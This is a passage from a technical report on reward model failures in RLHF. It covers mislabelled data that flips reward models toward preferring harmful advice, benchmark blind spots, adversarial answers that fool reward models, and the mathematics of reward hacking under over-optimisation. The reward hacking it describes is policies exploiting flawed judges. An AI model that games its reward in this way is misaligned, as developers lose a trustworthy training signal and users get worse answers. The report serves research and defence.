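(Elsewhere the paper gives 95.5% for the financial version, but its figures for the eight domains average 97.6%.) The reversal extended beyond the subject of the training data. After medical training, the model preferred the harmful answer in every home-safety pair, 97% of legal pairs, 83% of financial pairs and 55% of relationship pairs, the lowest rate. The Qwen-based model also preferred harmful advice, 91.5% of the time after medical training and 95.7% after financial training, against 7.3% for its control.

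The control also sometimes preferred harmful answers. Its preferred answers were longer, more hedged and often less specific than the alternatives, and the harmful answers in the test also tended to be more hedged. When Puri and Prakash updated all the parameters of the Llama-based model instead of a small added set, the control's preference for harm rose to 19.4%, still far below the medical version's 92.6%.

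### How the preference flipped

The angles in the table show where in the model the change took place. A reward model of this type reads the whole answer and produces a list of numbers, h, at the last token, the final word fragment of the text. It then multiplies h by a fixed list of weights, w, and adds up the results. Treated as vectors, this gives

r = w·h = ‖w‖ ‖h‖ cos α,

where α is the angle between the two. An angle below 90° gives a positive score and an angle above 90° a negative one. The length of w stayed close to 1 throughout, and that of h close to 145 in the Llama-based model, so only the angle could change the score much. In the original model, sound answers stood at 77.9°, which gives a score of about 30, and harmful answers at 92.8°, which gives about −7. The difference is the 37-point lead for sound advice.

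Training changed these angles in two ways. It made the vectors for sound and harmful answers nearly identical, reducing the angle between them from 27.6° to 3.5° after medical training and to 4.0° after politeness training, the control. Because this compression also happened in the control, it cannot be what made the model prefer harm. The second change, a slight rotation, happened only with the harmful labels and left harmful answers 1.0° to 1.4° closer to w than sound ones.

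Compression came first, removing about 70% of the original gap between the two angles in the Llama-based model in the first 10 of the 63 training steps. At that point the medical version still preferred the sound answer in 92% of pairs. A small rotation was then enough to reverse the order of the two angles, which had started 15° apart. Puri and Prakash have not shown that the reversal needs compression, and they found a case where it doesn't. When they trained the underlying Llama language model on the same pairs with direct preference optimisation, it began assigning the harmful answer a higher probability in about 70% of pairs, while its representations of the two answers moved further apart.

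Compression also makes the reversed preference much weaker than the original one. With a reward weight of 1, a lead of 2.6 points multiplies the odds of the harmful answer by about 14, whereas the original lead of 37 points in the other direction made that answer practically impossible. At small weights, the reward would do damage mainly by no longer suppressing harmful advice. Rescaling the scores to a standard spread before training would undo this weakening.

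The reversal was weaker outside practical advice. On eight open-ended questions from the research on emergent misalignment, the medical version of the Llama-based model preferred the harmful answer in 16.9% of 800 pairs and the financial version in 36.9%, against 0.5% for the original. The rate depended heavily on the question. For the financial version, it was 90% on a question about a husband, 68% on one about making a quick buck, and 3% on one about historical figures. The Qwen-based model preferred the harmful answer more often, in 23.7% of pairs after medical training and 51.0% after financial training. The models therefore seem to have learned something closer to "prefer bad advice" than to "prefer harm".

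Both reward models come from the same developer, nearly every result comes from a single training run, and language models wrote all the pairs. Puri and Prakash also did not train a language model against the reversed rewards. They show that a small amount of mislabelled data can reverse a strong reward model's preferences on a wide range of advice, but not how often this happens by accident.

### Why a standard benchmark missed it

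Puri and Prakash ran their reversed models on *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a harder successor to RewardBench. It has 1,865 prompts in six areas: factuality, precise instruction following, maths, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several correct answers. In most areas the reward model has to score one good answer above three bad ones, so random guessing scores 25%. The final score is the unweighted average of the six area scores.

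The Llama-based model's overall score fell from 83.8% to 78.5% after medical training and to 79.0% after financial training. Both trained versions still beat the unmodified Qwen-based model, which scored 77.9%. A developer choosing by overall score would therefore have picked either version over the Qwen-based model, even though both preferred harmful advice almost every time and the Qwen-based model never did. On the safety section, the Llama-based model's score fell from 96.3% to 85.3% after medical training and to 89.8% after financial training.

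The main reason is that the benchmark barely tests this kind of harm. Its safety section checks whether a model ranks refusals and compliant answers correctly when a request may be dangerous, whereas Puri and Prakash used innocent questions with dangerous advice in the answers. Because the overall score is an average, it would drop by only 16 points, from 83.8% to 67.8%, if a model failed every safety item. That is close to the 68.3% that Liu, Zeng and colleagues report for their 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, so a reader who saw only the overall score could mistake a model with reversed safety preferences for a weaker one.

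The same arithmetic applies to any average. A reward model that is right 10% of the time on one prompt in twenty and 90% of the time on the rest has an overall accuracy of 86%. A test of the weak area would quickly reveal the problem. The medical version's preferences were reversed least on relationship advice, but even there it would make about 11 errors in a test of 20 pairs, while the original model made none in 100.

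Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of each error. A reward model that ranks nine pairs correctly by 0.1 points and one pair wrongly by 5 points is 90% accurate. With a reward weight of 1, its scores multiply the odds of the better answer by 1.1 in each of the nine pairs, but multiply the odds of the worse answer by 148 in the other pair. For the same reason, RewardBench 2 did not detect the compression, although the spread of the Llama-based model's scores on the benchmark's own items shrank by a factor of three to six.

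Benchmark scores predict how well a reward model performs in some uses. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers on seven tasks and found a correlation of 0.87 between the benchmark score and the quality of the answers picked. The scores were less predictive for reinforcement learning. Among 17 reward models, those with scores from 49.8% to 68.5% led to similarly good language models, and some of the top scorers brought no improvement because they had been built on a different base model from the one being trained. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is a prerequisite for good training but "not sufficient". For the original RewardBench, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top models, higher scores went with worse results after training.

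### Errors that turn up only in a search

A fixed test can contain only failures that its designers thought of. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) searched for others automatically in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*. They trained a language model to write answers that a target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores very low. The language model's reward was r₁ − λr₂ when the target's score, r₁, was above its average for ordinary answers to the prompt, and a penalty when r₁ was below that average. Here r₂ is the second reward model's score, and λ was about 10.

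The search worked on three models that were then near the top of RewardBench. An attack succeeded if the target model scored the new answer above an ordinary one but human judges thought the new answer was worse. The success rate was 100% against Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, 83% against Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward and 79% against Nemotron-4-340B-Reward. Training a language model for too long against the same rewards produced such answers only 18–24% of the time.

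Each attacked model had a different weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt. The 70-billion-parameter Nemotron accepted gibberish in the middle of a long text, and the 340-billion-parameter one gave higher scores to answers without punctuation. Attacks on one Nemotron did not work on the other. A developer could therefore catch some of these errors by comparing two reward models, but this would miss errors that both models share, and so does the search.

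Disagreement between reward models is also a poor predictor of low quality in ordinary answers. In a simulated setting with a known gold reward, Bukharin and colleagues found a correlation between disagreement and quality of only −0.05 for answers from the starting policy, compared with −0.70 for adversarial answers.

Adding about 1,000 of the adversarial answers to the training data as rejected examples made a reward model much harder to fool. After two rounds, the search no longer found answers that fooled it, and language models could train against the new reward two to three times as long before their quality fell. The reward model's RewardBench score rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, so the benchmark barely reflected the gain in robustness.

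The starting policy would almost never write the answers that trigger these extreme errors, so they barely affect how well the proxy tracks the gold reward under p and do not make a reward model severely misaligned in the sense used here. They matter once optimisation moves the policy towards such answers.

### How common is severe reversal?

Leading public reward models rank answers better than chance on average. All of the top 20 on RM-Bench did in 2024, and the top 21 on RewardBench 2 scored at least 72.5%, against 25% for guessing. The published cases of below-chance averages involve an obvious misuse of language models trained with direct preference optimisation. Such a model can serve as a reward model if one compares the probability it gives an answer with the probability the original model gave. When Liu, Yao and colleagues left out the original model, two of these rewards scored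 44.6% and 47.8% on RM-Bench. Including the original model raised the scores to 58.8% and 57.5%.

Reversal on particular kinds of prompt is much better documented, in the results on style and the sycophancy tests by Shapira and colleagues. Their figure of 30–40% is close to a per-prompt reversal rate, but every prompt contained a false suggestion, and the mix of answers differed from what a language model would normally produce.

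No one appears to have published a survey of how often commercially used reward models are anti-aligned on answers from their own reference policies. The studies above tested openly released models, mostly on answers written by other language models. Outsiders have largely not examined companies' internal reward models or the combinations of signals that companies train on. Measuring the rate would require drawing several answers to each prompt from the reference policy, obtaining a trusted gold reward for each answer, and checking for each prompt whether the reward model's scores rise with the gold rewards.

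## What happens when a policy is optimised hard against a flawed reward?

As a policy trains against a flawed reward, the gold reward usually rises at first. With more optimisation it levels off and often falls, sometimes below its starting value, while the proxy reward keeps rising. High scores come partly from the reward model's mistakes, so any method that favours high scores also favours those mistakes. Strong optimisation also produces answers that the reference policy rarely gives, and the reward model's mistakes on these answers can be much larger.

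### Selecting high scores selects overestimates

Khalaf and colleagues compare best-of-n sampling to an auction. Each bidder estimates what an item is worth and the highest bid wins, so the winner has probably overestimated the item's value and pays too much, a problem known as the winner's curse. Similarly, best-of-n selects the answer with the highest proxy reward, and that reward is probably an overestimate of the answer's quality.

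Suppose the gold rewards of the reference policy's answers follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward model adds an independent error with the same distribution. The highest-scoring of 16 answers then has an average score of 2.5 but an average gold reward of 1.25. For the highest-scoring of 1,000, the averages are 4.6 and 2.3, so the average overestimate grows from 1.25 to 2.3.

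The gold reward rose too, however. Gao and colleagues prove that when the gold reward and an independent error both follow normal distributions, the average gold reward of answers with score r is

E[g | r] = E[g] + (r − E[r]) · Var(g) / (Var(g) + Var(error)).

The fraction is always positive, so a higher score means a higher gold reward on average. Noise of this kind makes the proxy overestimate the gold reward and wastes some of the optimisation, but it never makes the policy worse.

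The gold reward falls only if the answers the proxy scores highest are worse than those it scores slightly lower. Suppose 49.5% of the reference policy's answers are good, with a gold reward of 1, and 49.5% are mediocre, with a gold reward of 0. The proxy scores all of these correctly. The remaining 1% are exploits, which have a gold reward of −1 but a proxy reward of 2. Best-of-n returns an exploit whenever the n answers include one.

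| n | Chance of an exploit | Average proxy reward | Average gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| 16 | 15% | 1.15 | 0.70 |
| 64 | 47% | 1.47 | 0.05 |
| 256 | 92% | 1.92 | −0.85 |

The gold reward peaks at n = 5. Khalaf and colleagues call such a point the hacking threshold. Beyond it, the proxy reward and the KL divergence keep rising while the gold reward falls. Checking ordinary answers would give little warning in this example, because the correlation between the two rewards under the reference policy is 0.83, and a sample of 100 answers would contain about one exploit.

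### The first measurements

Stiennon and colleagues looked for this threshold in 2020. They trained summarisation policies against an early version of their reward model, varying the strength of the KL penalty, and asked labellers to compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, people's preference for them fell further and further below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the predictions became anti-correlated with people's choices.

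That reward model was not necessarily anti-aligned in the sense used here, because the reversal appeared on answers from heavily optimised policies, not on those from the reference policy. The same method worked well with less optimisation. Labellers preferred the final 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained only to imitate human summaries.

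Stiennon and colleagues also saw over-optimisation with ROUGE, an automatic measure of how much a summary's wording overlaps with a reference summary. Under best-of-n, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level with ROUGE than with any of the learned rewards. A metric can also become less informative when a policy is trained on a different reward. ROUGE agreed with labellers on about 57% of comparisons between summaries from the imitation-trained models, but on only about 50%, no better than chance, for policies trained on human feedback.

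Gao and colleagues fitted formulas to the rise and fall in 2022, using models from the GPT-3 family. They plotted the gold reward against d = √KL, the square root of the divergence from the reference policy. Normally distributed scores show why the square root is a natural scale. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1, a reward weight of β raises their average by β at a KL cost of β²/2, so the average score rises in a straight line with d. The gold reward fell below such a line. Writing a and b for the fitted coefficients, its gain over the reference policy was

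d(a − b·d) for best-of-n, and

d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning.

Gao and colleagues attribute the b term mainly to answers unlike those the reward model trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. They suggest that ordinary noise affects the a term, by making the gold reward rise more slowly than the proxy from the start.

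For best-of-n, setting the derivative a − 2b·d to zero puts the peak at d = a/(2b), where the gain is a²/(4b). With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gain peaks at 1 when d = 2, which is a KL of 4, or about 150 samples. It falls to zero at d = 4, which is a KL of 16, or about 24 million samples. At 10,000 samples the gain is still 0.81.

For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at log d = a/b − 1. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the peak is at d = 2.7, or a KL of 7.4, where the gain is 1.36. The gain falls to zero at d = 7.4, or a KL of 55. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, KL grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grows roughly in proportion to the steps. Reinforcement learning can therefore overshoot much more easily than best-of-n. In this example, it would lose its whole gain after about 2.7 times as many steps as it took to reach the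 peak, while best-of-n would need about 160,000 times as many samples.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then accurately predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning cannot hold very close to the start of optimisation, where its slope is infinite. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so gold reward fell more slowly with them. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL.

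A KL penalty did not improve the gold reward at any given KL. It only made training settle at a lower KL, much like early stopping, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

These smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts are much more erratic. One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of 10 answers by proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100, about a tornado, had a higher proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000, about a pothole, had the highest proxy and gold scores of the three.

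### What later experiments found

The same pattern appears in methods that train no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) evaluates direct preference optimisation and related methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 instead of the gold reward. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. Correcting for answer length during training did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

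Laidlaw and colleagues measured how far the true reward can fall when a policy is trained on a proxy without regularisation to keep it near its starting point. In their language-model test, a smaller reward model was the proxy and a larger, more robust one supplied the true reward. Training cut the median true reward from 16.37 to 9.16. The true reward also fell below its starting value in their four other environments. In the insulin-dosing simulation, where the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin, it dropped from −72,600 to −599,000. All five proxies had correlated positively with the true reward on the starting policy's behaviour.

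A policy can learn to exploit a reward model even when the reward model can see the correct answer. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026), a 0.5-billion-parameter language model trained on grade-school maths problems, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model judged its answers against the correct ones. The policy learned to exploit the judge, and its true reward collapsed. Both models were small, and a stronger judge would probably be harder to fool. But the result matters for current practice because some recent projects have dropped the KL penalty for tasks where fixed rules check the answers. Ackermann and colleagues warn that dropping it risks reward hacking when the reward comes from a reward model or a judge.

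KL also remains a poor way to compare optimisation methods, because the same KL can mean strong optimisation with one method and much weaker optimisation with another. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) calculated the highest average score that any policy could reach at each KL. They then compared several methods with this limit on summarisation and safety. Best-of-n came close to it throughout, while PPO and GRPO, a newer reinforcement-learning algorithm, stayed well below it.

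Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the peak depends on the amount of preference data, which Gao and colleagues had not been able to describe with a clean formula. Their theory treats the gold rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. If all answers are relevant to the prompt, no policy that learns from M comparisons and stays within a KL of K can gain more than

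s·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2M)}).

The limit on K comes from the KL budget, as in the earlier example with normal scores. The limit on M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and carry no information about the rest, so the policy can at best pick the top answer out of 2M. The expected maximum of that many normal draws grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. The ceiling is 3.8s with 600 comparisons and 5.2s with 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises it by 37%. Once K passes about 7 in the first case or 13 in the second, further optimisation cannot raise the ceiling.

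To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard and trained Qwen3 proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they sampled up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached at any n. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, while a straight line in M explained 57.1%. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, so the exact form can't be determined from the smallest proxy alone, but √(log M) fit better for the larger proxies. The pattern also held when random noise changed a third of the labels. More data allows more optimisation, but each doubling helps less than the one before.

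### Why correlation on ordinary answers is not enough

A proxy can correlate well with the gold reward and still lead to a worse policy, because answers that are rare under the reference policy barely affect the correlation but can become common under optimisation.

How much protection a given correlation offers depends on how far the policy moves. Measure both rewards in standard deviations under the reference policy, let ρ be the correlation between them, and suppose a new policy π raises the average proxy reward by δ. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the change in the gold reward, and Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive a sharper one:

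gold gain ≥ ρδ − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − δ²).

Here χ² is another measure of how far π is from the reference policy p. It is the average of π/p over answers from π, minus 1, so it is very large when π often gives answers that p almost never gives.

If the scores follow a normal distribution and π is the tilted distribution, then χ² = exp(δ²) − 1. With a correlation of 0.9, raising the proxy by one standard deviation raises the gold reward by at least 0.53, but raising it by two could lower the gold reward by as much as 1.27. A gain is guaranteed only up to about 1.65 standard deviations, which is a KL of only 1.4. With a correlation of 0.5, even an increase of one standard deviation could lower the gold reward by as much as 0.23.

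These are worst cases rather than forecasts. In them, the gold reward rises with the score over the ordinary range and then falls sharply at the highest scores, as it did for the exploits above. The bound also holds only if the reference policy can produce every answer the new policy gives. Liu, Sun and Zheng point out that the correlation puts no limit on how bad the true reward can be for behaviour the reference policy never shows.

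### Heavy-tailed errors

A KL penalty is meant to keep the policy close to answers on which the reward model is reliable. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that this penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of values above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−ct) with c > 0. Extreme values are still rare under such a distribution, but much more common than under a normal one.

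Consider a policy that behaves exactly like the reference policy except that, with probability 10/t, it gives an answer with a score above t. If ordinary scores average about zero, this raises the average score by at least about 10, however large t is. The KL cost is roughly

(10/t) · log((10/t) / P(score > t)).

Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³, which is heavy-tailed. The KL divergence from the original policy needed for a fixed gain in average reward is then 0.15 for t = 1,000 and 0.0003 for t = 1,000,000. It gets smaller as the policy uses rarer and more extreme answers. If the chance is e^(−t) instead, the KL divergence is about 10 in both cases.

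With heavy-tailed errors, a policy can therefore reach any average score while staying arbitrarily close to the reference policy. If the gold reward has light tails, such a policy earns almost no additional gold reward. For t = 1,000,000, the policy gives its usual answers 99.999% of the time, and nearly all of the apparent improvement comes from the reward model's errors on the other 0.001%. In this report's notation, Z is infinite for every positive β, so the tilted distribution does not exist.

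A language model with a length limit has finitely many possible answers, so its scores have a maximum and the theorem cannot apply literally. The theorem is still a good approximation if the scores are heavy-tailed up to very high values. Kwa and colleagues also note that the policies in their proof are only one family among many that score well, and that training may not find them.

Tests of two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, found little sign of heavy tails, and most of the score distributions looked roughly normal. An automated search for high-scoring text against the larger model found an answer only 1.9 points above the average, which the reference chat model would almost never write. Giving that answer 1% of the time would raise the average score by about 0.02, with a KL divergence of 13 from the reference model. Two small models from that period are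 weak evidence about reward models in general, and a better search might have found higher scores.

Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty can raise the gold reward without limit if errors are light-tailed and independent of the gold reward, and the gold reward itself has light tails and no upper bound. Yet Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall. Kwa and colleagues think the likely reason is that errors depend on quality, because the features that wrongly raise a reward model's score may also make an answer worse.

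This problem can occur even when the proxy's errors average zero at every quality level. In an example adapted from Kwa and colleagues, the gold reward follows a standard normal distribution. The proxy's errors have a standard deviation of 2 for answers with a gold reward between −1 and 1, and the proxy scores all other answers exactly right. The probability that an answer has a gold reward of at least 10 is below 10⁻²³. A middling answer with a gold reward near 1 needs an error of about 9 to reach the same score, which has a probability of about 3 in a million. Almost every answer that scores above 10 is therefore middling, and selecting for higher scores cannot raise the average gold reward past about 1.

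### How the loss grows with the reward weight

Monteiro Paes and colleagues compare a policy trained on the proxy with one trained on the gold reward at the same weight. Write the proxy as r = g + e, where e is the error on each answer. Then

π_β ∝ p · exp(βg) · exp(βe).

Optimising against the proxy therefore produces the same policy as the gold reward would, except that the proxy's error further shifts the odds between answers. If the proxy overrates an answer by 1 point relative to the others, the error multiplies that answer's odds by 2.7 when β = 1, by 148 when β = 5 and by about 22,000 when β = 10. This effect grows exponentially with the reward weight β, which rises as the KL penalty falls.

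In the earlier example with 1% exploits, the proxy is exact except that it overrates each exploit by 3 points:

| Reward weight β | Average gold reward, trained on gold | Average gold reward, trained on proxy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.98 | −0.05 | 1.03 |
| 6 | 1.00 | −0.78 | 1.78 |

The loss stays small at low weights, then rises quickly once exploits become common. It cannot keep growing exponentially, because the gold rewards in this example lie between −1 and 1.

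Monteiro Paes and colleagues also prove that, for bounded rewards, the loss is at most the product of a constant, the standard deviation of the gold reward and the root-mean-square error of the proxy, with the last two measured on answers from the reference policy. The constant depends on the weight, so a small average error is not enough to make a proxy safe. In the example, the root-mean-square error is only 0.3, but for the bound to hold, the constant must be at least 0.4 at a weight of 1 and at least 11 at a weight of 6. An error estimate from the reference policy's answers is therefore useful only together with the weight at which the developer plans to train.

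### When the gold reward does not fall

If a reward model makes the same error on every answer to a prompt, the error does no harm at any weight, because adding a constant to the scores doesn't change the tilted distribution.

A proxy that ranks every answer correctly also need not cause a decline, even if it distorts the size of the differences between answers. Best-of-n then picks the same answer as it would with the gold reward. With a tilted distribution, the trade-off between reward and KL changes, but a larger weight still moves probability from worse answers to better ones. High benchmark accuracy does not establish that the ranking is correct throughout, because the order also has to be right among the rare, high-scoring answers.

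Limited data alone need not cause a decline either. In the theory of Aouad and colleagues, the ideal proxy scores each answer at its expected gold reward given the available comparisons. An answer with few comparisons gets a score close to the overall average, and a lucky win raises it only slightly. For any policy that learns only from those comparisons, expected gold reward equals expected proxy reward. Optimising this proxy harder may stop helping, but it does not make the policy worse on average. Ordinary reward models lack this property because Bradley–Terry training can give an answer a very high score after a single win.

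## What decides whether the best weight is positive, zero or negative?

The best weight on a proxy, meaning the one that gives the highest average gold reward, depends on how the proxy's scores vary with the gold reward among answers to the same prompt. A small positive weight raises the average gold reward if higher-scoring answers tend to be better, and a small negative weight raises it if they tend to be worse. Whether a larger weight in the same direction helps further depends on which answers it makes common. If drift from the reference policy were also penalised, the best weight would tend to be closer to zero.

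### The covariance identity

Since π_β = p·exp(βr)/Z, the log-probability of an answer y is

log π_β(y) = log p(y) + βr(y) − log Z.

As β increases, the middle term grows at the rate r(y), and log Z grows at a rate equal to the average score under π_β. The probability of y therefore changes at the rate

π_β(y)·(r(y) − E_{π_β}[r]).

Raising the weight makes an answer more likely exactly when its score is above the current average. Multiplying by the gold reward g(y) and summing over all answers gives

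d/dβ E_{π_β}[g] = E_{π_β}[r·g] − E_{π_β}[r]·E_{π_β}[g] = Cov_{π_β}(r, g).

Shapira and colleagues prove this identity in their work on sycophancy, where g measures an unwanted behaviour, so a positive covariance is undesirable. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, applies the same rule to a tilt that changes the frequency of prompts rather than answers. The derivation also holds for negative β.

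At β = 0 the policy is p, so the slope is the covariance on the reference policy's own answers. A proxy is anti-aligned when this covariance is negative. In the earlier two-answer example, with A correct, the covariance is 0.4 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.24. A weight of 0.1 should then raise the share of correct answers from 40% to about 42.4%, which matches the exact figure.

When every answer is simply right or wrong, the covariance equals

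q(1 − q) × (average score of right answers − average score of wrong ones),

where q is the share of right answers. The sign depends only on which group scores higher on average. The factor q(1 − q) means that a small weight has little effect in either direction if the reference policy is almost always right or almost always wrong.

For larger weights, Shapira and colleagues give the exact change:

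E_{π_β}[g] − E_p[g] = Cov_p(exp(βr), g) / Z.

This can have a different sign from Cov_p(r, g), because exp(βr) puts most of its weight on the highest scores when β is large. Best-of-n changes gold reward by a similar covariance, n·Cov_p(Uⁿ⁻¹, g), where U is the share of the reference policy's answers that score no higher than the given one. The result depends only on how the scores rank the answers, not on the gaps between scores.

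In one common training method, a developer samples answers, keeps those that pass a proxy test and trains the model to imitate them. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) proves that the resulting gain in true reward is the covariance under p divided by the average pass rate, so the covariance gives the whole change and not just its initial direction. Filtering with an anti-aligned test therefore makes the model worse, even though the training never optimises a score directly.

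### Averaging covariances, not pooling answers

A developer normally uses one weight for all prompts, so the slope of the overall gold reward is the average of the covariances for the individual prompts. Computing one covariance over all the answers together can give the wrong sign.

Suppose an easy prompt has two equally likely answers, with gold rewards 0.8 and 0.9 and proxy scores 6 and 5. A hard prompt also has two equally likely answers, with gold rewards 0.1 and 0.2 and proxy scores 2 and 1. Across all four answers the correlation is +0.93, because the proxy gives higher scores to both answers to the easy prompt. Within each prompt the correlation is −1, so any positive weight makes the worse answer more likely.

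The law of total covariance separates the two effects:

pooled covariance = average covariance within prompts + covariance between the prompts' averages.

Tilting can change only which answer a prompt gets, so the second term is irrelevant, though it can be large in practice. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The scores correlated with the reference ratings at 0.47 overall but only 0.27 within prompts. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference ratings. Picking GPT-5's top-scoring answer to each prompt gave 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect judge would have given.

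A weak correlation within prompts can come from a coarse scoring scale rather than poor judgement. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and two thirds of answer pairs tied. On a different set of 7,000 pairs, Landesberg found that scoring each answer separately achieved 21% of the possible improvement, while asking the same model to compare the two answers directly achieved 61%. It is therefore worth checking whether the scoring scale has hidden useful information before giving a proxy a weight of zero.

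### One turning point, under a condition

The identity gives the slope at one weight, not the whole curve. Khalaf and colleagues set out to show that the curve has a simple shape. Their theorem concerns a family of policies controlled by one setting θ, such as the weight or the number of samples, and it assumes that:

- for any two settings, the ratio of an answer's probability at the larger setting to its probability at the smaller one rises strictly with its score;
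- the rate at which an answer's log-probability changes with θ is continuous in the score and rises strictly with it;
- the gold reward is bounded and non-negative.

They conclude that the average gold reward either moves in one direction as θ grows or has exactly one turning point. Tilted distributions and best-of-n meet the first two conditions, and adding a constant makes any bounded reward non-negative.

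These conditions are not quite enough. In one counterexample, four answers have proxy scores 0, 1, 2 and 3, gold rewards 0, 1, 0 and 1, and reference probabilities 0.9, 0.098899, 0.0011 and 0.000001. The average gold reward is 0.10 at β = 0, rises to 0.61 near β = 3.4, falls to 0.36 near β = 5.75 and then climbs towards 1. The proof has a gap because it applies a classical result about averaging a fixed function to a function that changes with θ.

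For tilted distributions, the conclusion holds if the gold reward is single-peaked when the answers are sorted by proxy score, so that it rises and then falls, or moves in only one direction. For any level c, the average gold reward is above c exactly when the sum of p·exp(βr)·(g − c) over all answers is positive. As β increases, this sum changes sign no more often than g − c does along the sorted answers, and if it changes equally often, the signs come in the same order. This property is related to Descartes' rule of signs for polynomials. *Growth-Optimal E-Variables and an extension to the multivariate Csiszár-Sanov-Chernoff Theorem* (2024) describes it as a largely forgotten property of exponential families, which include tilted distributions. If the gold reward has one peak, g − c changes sign at most twice, so the curve of average gold reward against β crosses any level at most twice.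 It therefore can't have two peaks, because it would then cross some level at least three times. *On Normal Variance-Mean Mixtures* (2011) uses the same reasoning for a different family of averages.

When this condition holds, the covariance at β = 0 determines the sign of the best weight, however large that weight is. The curve over all weights has at most one peak, and the slope at zero shows which side it is on. If the slope is zero because the scores carry no information about quality, the curve is flat, and the best weight is zero because any other weight adds drift without benefit.

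Khalaf and colleagues name four cases, which look like this for a tilt that starts from β = 0:

| Case | Gold reward at small positive weights | Gold reward at large positive weights | Best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Rises | Rises | Positive, as large as drift allows |
| Reward hacking | Rises | Falls | Positive, at the peak |
| Reward grokking | Falls | Rises | Negative, zero or very large |
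| Immediate decline | Falls | Falls | Zero, or negative if allowed |

The covariance under p determines the direction at small weights. At very large weights, the policy produces almost only the highest-scoring answers, so the direction depends on whether the top answer is better than the runner-up. Khalaf and colleagues instead infer the initial direction from how the gold reward changes among the lowest-scoring answers, but for a tilt, that change shows the direction at very negative weights, not at zero.

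In reward grokking, the sign of the covariance between score and gold reward at zero weight can mislead. Suppose three answers have scores 0, 1 and 2, gold rewards 0.5, 0 and 1, and reference probabilities 0.5, 0.49 and 0.01. The covariance is −0.11, and a weight of 2 cuts the average gold reward from 0.26 to 0.17. A developer who tested only small weights would therefore choose a negative weight, but no negative weight can raise the average above 0.5, while a weight of 6 raises it to 0.89.

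When the decline is immediate, Khalaf and colleagues recommend the reference policy itself, which corresponds to a weight of zero. They consider only positive weights, including in HedgeTune, their method for finding the peak. If negative weights are allowed, the search can be extended below zero.

Nobody has shown that gold rewards on real prompts are usually single-peaked when responses are ordered by proxy score. Gao and colleagues' riddle about something full of holes is a small piece of evidence against this, because the gold score fell and then rose again as the proxy score increased.

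### Five answers and two proxies

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives an example small enough to calculate exactly. A prompt has five possible answers, and two proxies score them:

| Answer | Reference probability | Gold reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
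| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A scores the common answers nearly correctly but overrates the rare answers d and e. Proxy B scores every answer exactly or nearly exactly right except a, the worst and most common answer, which it scores highest.

Under the reference policy, proxy A's covariance with the gold reward is +0.103. For proxy B, the average product of score and gold reward is 0.203, and the product of their averages is 0.751 × 0.309 = 0.232, so the covariance is about −0.028. Both proxies meet the single-peak condition, so these signs should hold for weights of any size.

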